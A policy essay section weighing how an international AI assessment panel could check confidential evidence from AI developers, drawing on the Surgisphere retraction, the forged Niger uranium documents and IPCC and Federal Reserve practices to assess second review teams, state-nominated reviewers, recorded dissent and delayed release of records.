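A case from 2020 shows what can happen when outsiders cannot check a study's data. In May, The Lancet published a study linking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in COVID-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to have records of about 96,000 patients. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outsiders then noticed problems in the data, including more COVID-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded.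 Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full data, citing confidentiality, and three of the four authors retracted the paper less than two weeks after it appeared.

Outsiders caught the problem because the published numbers were detailed enough to compare with public records. If the paper had reported only that the drug appeared dangerous, they would have had much less to work with. No AI developer is known to have invented data for an evaluator, but panel members who saw only tables prepared by a company would be in much the same position as the researchers who trusted Surgisphere.

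A panel would lack most of the usual protections if nobody else checked its evidence. Nobody else could apply to see the developer's records, and no other company could repeat the developer's year of research. The developer would also control what the panel's readers saw. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's assessment of research speed, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

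One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but a review by another METR employee would not satisfy a critic like Gyges, who thinks METR as a whole is too close to Anthropic.

### How excluded governments might react

Governments have reason to be wary of secret evidence from other countries. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger. That February, it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about the alleged deal. About a month later, the agency told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic, having compared their format and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government. Until then, other governments had been unable to test the accusation.

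An AI panel could meet similar suspicion even if its finding were correct. If three readers from allied countries reported that research at American companies was speeding up only slightly, other governments might suspect them of protecting those companies. If they reported a dramatic speed-up, the same governments might see an excuse for new export controls. Better statistics would do little to change either view, because the governments would be objecting to the people who had read the records.

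### What would a second team cost?

The panel could ask a second team of vetted experts to repeat part of the review before seeing the first team's conclusions. If each team had a 20% chance of missing a particular mistake, and those chances were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. But both teams would miss some of the same things. If the company had left a research group out of its records, neither team would probably notice.

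METR's assessment of research speed took roughly 27 person-weeks of work. Repeating all of it would take about as much work again, plus more of the developer's time. Checking a fifth of it would take five or six person-weeks, and the second team could concentrate on the figures that matter most to the conclusion, such as those from a survey with missing answers. Adding three readers to the first three would also roughly double the risk of a leak.

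### Reviewers named by sceptical states

A sceptical government is more likely to believe a reviewer it has chosen. The panel could ask the Chinese government to suggest several people to review American developers, and the US government to suggest several to review Chinese developers. Each developer could reject some candidates but not all.

This remedy could have the greatest drawbacks, because a developer that would admit three panel members might withdraw if a rival government had chosen one of them. The developer's own government might also forbid the visit. A nominating government could tell its reviewer to object regardless of what the records showed, so reviewers should be able to publish comments but not block the report.

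A more limited review would keep the company's secrets from the reviewer. The reviewer could watch the readers draw a random sample, inspect the program that combines the figures and test it on invented data. That would show whether the readers had followed a fair method, but not whether the company's figures were true. Some governments might accept it, especially if the alternative was no review.

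### Recorded dissent and delayed release

Publishing disagreements would cost almost no money. The IPCC already tells authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. On an AI panel, a dissenting reader might be unable to give the full argument, but could still write, "I estimate 1.2, because I give less weight to the company's internal forecasts." Governments would then know the size of the disagreement and roughly what caused it.

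The panel could also promise to release confidential records after a fixed period. The IPCC has a milder version of this practice. Its *AR6 WGI Guidance note on Confidentiality* (2017) tells authors to keep drafts, reviewers' comments and their own replies confidential until the report is complete, when most of this material becomes public. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years.

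People may be more careful when they expect their words to be published, but they can also be less frank. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage studied the Federal Reserve's transcripts and found that officials became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew the public would eventually read their words. A panel could reduce this effect by releasing the records and each reader's final opinion but not a transcript of the readers' discussions.

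Three years might be long enough to withhold experiment counts and old computing budgets, but not training methods still in use, and the panel should never release a pathogen protocol. The developer would have to agree to the release date at the start and leave a copy of the records with an escrow agent, since it might later change owners or regret its promise. Investors could also use the released records to sue the developer over its earlier statements.

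The larger problem with delayed release is that outsiders would find mistakes late. If the panel published a finding in 2027 and released the records in 2030, governments would already have acted on the finding. Some of the people who read the records for the panel might also have left it by then. Delayed release would therefore work better alongside a second team than as a replacement for one.

### Should a headline finding ever rest on secret evidence alone?

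As a stricter safeguard, the panel could keep a finding out of its summary unless public evidence also supported it. The panel could then use confidential records to narrow an estimate or raise its confidence in it, but readers could still check at least part of the evidence.

METR's November assessment would be a difficult case for this rule. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to maintain. METR published a trend that included those scores, but outsiders could not rerun the tests on models they did not have. The panel would have to decide whether a published figure counts as public evidence if nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

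If evidence from unreleased models did not count, governments might have to wait for a warning until the company released the models, which could take months or never happen. That would repeat the mistake of excluding sound studies because their data are private. But if any published figure counted, a developer could satisfy the rule by releasing one convenient number.

The rule would work better as a default with a narrow exception. If the panel found evidence of a serious and urgent danger, it could put a warning in its summary without public evidence, provided that a second team had read the records and agreed. The summary should state that the warning rests on confidential evidence and give a date by which the panel will publish more or explain why it cannot. The panel would sometimes raise a false alarm this way and lose some credibility each time. Less urgent findings, such as a modest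 change in the pace of research, could wait until public evidence supported them.
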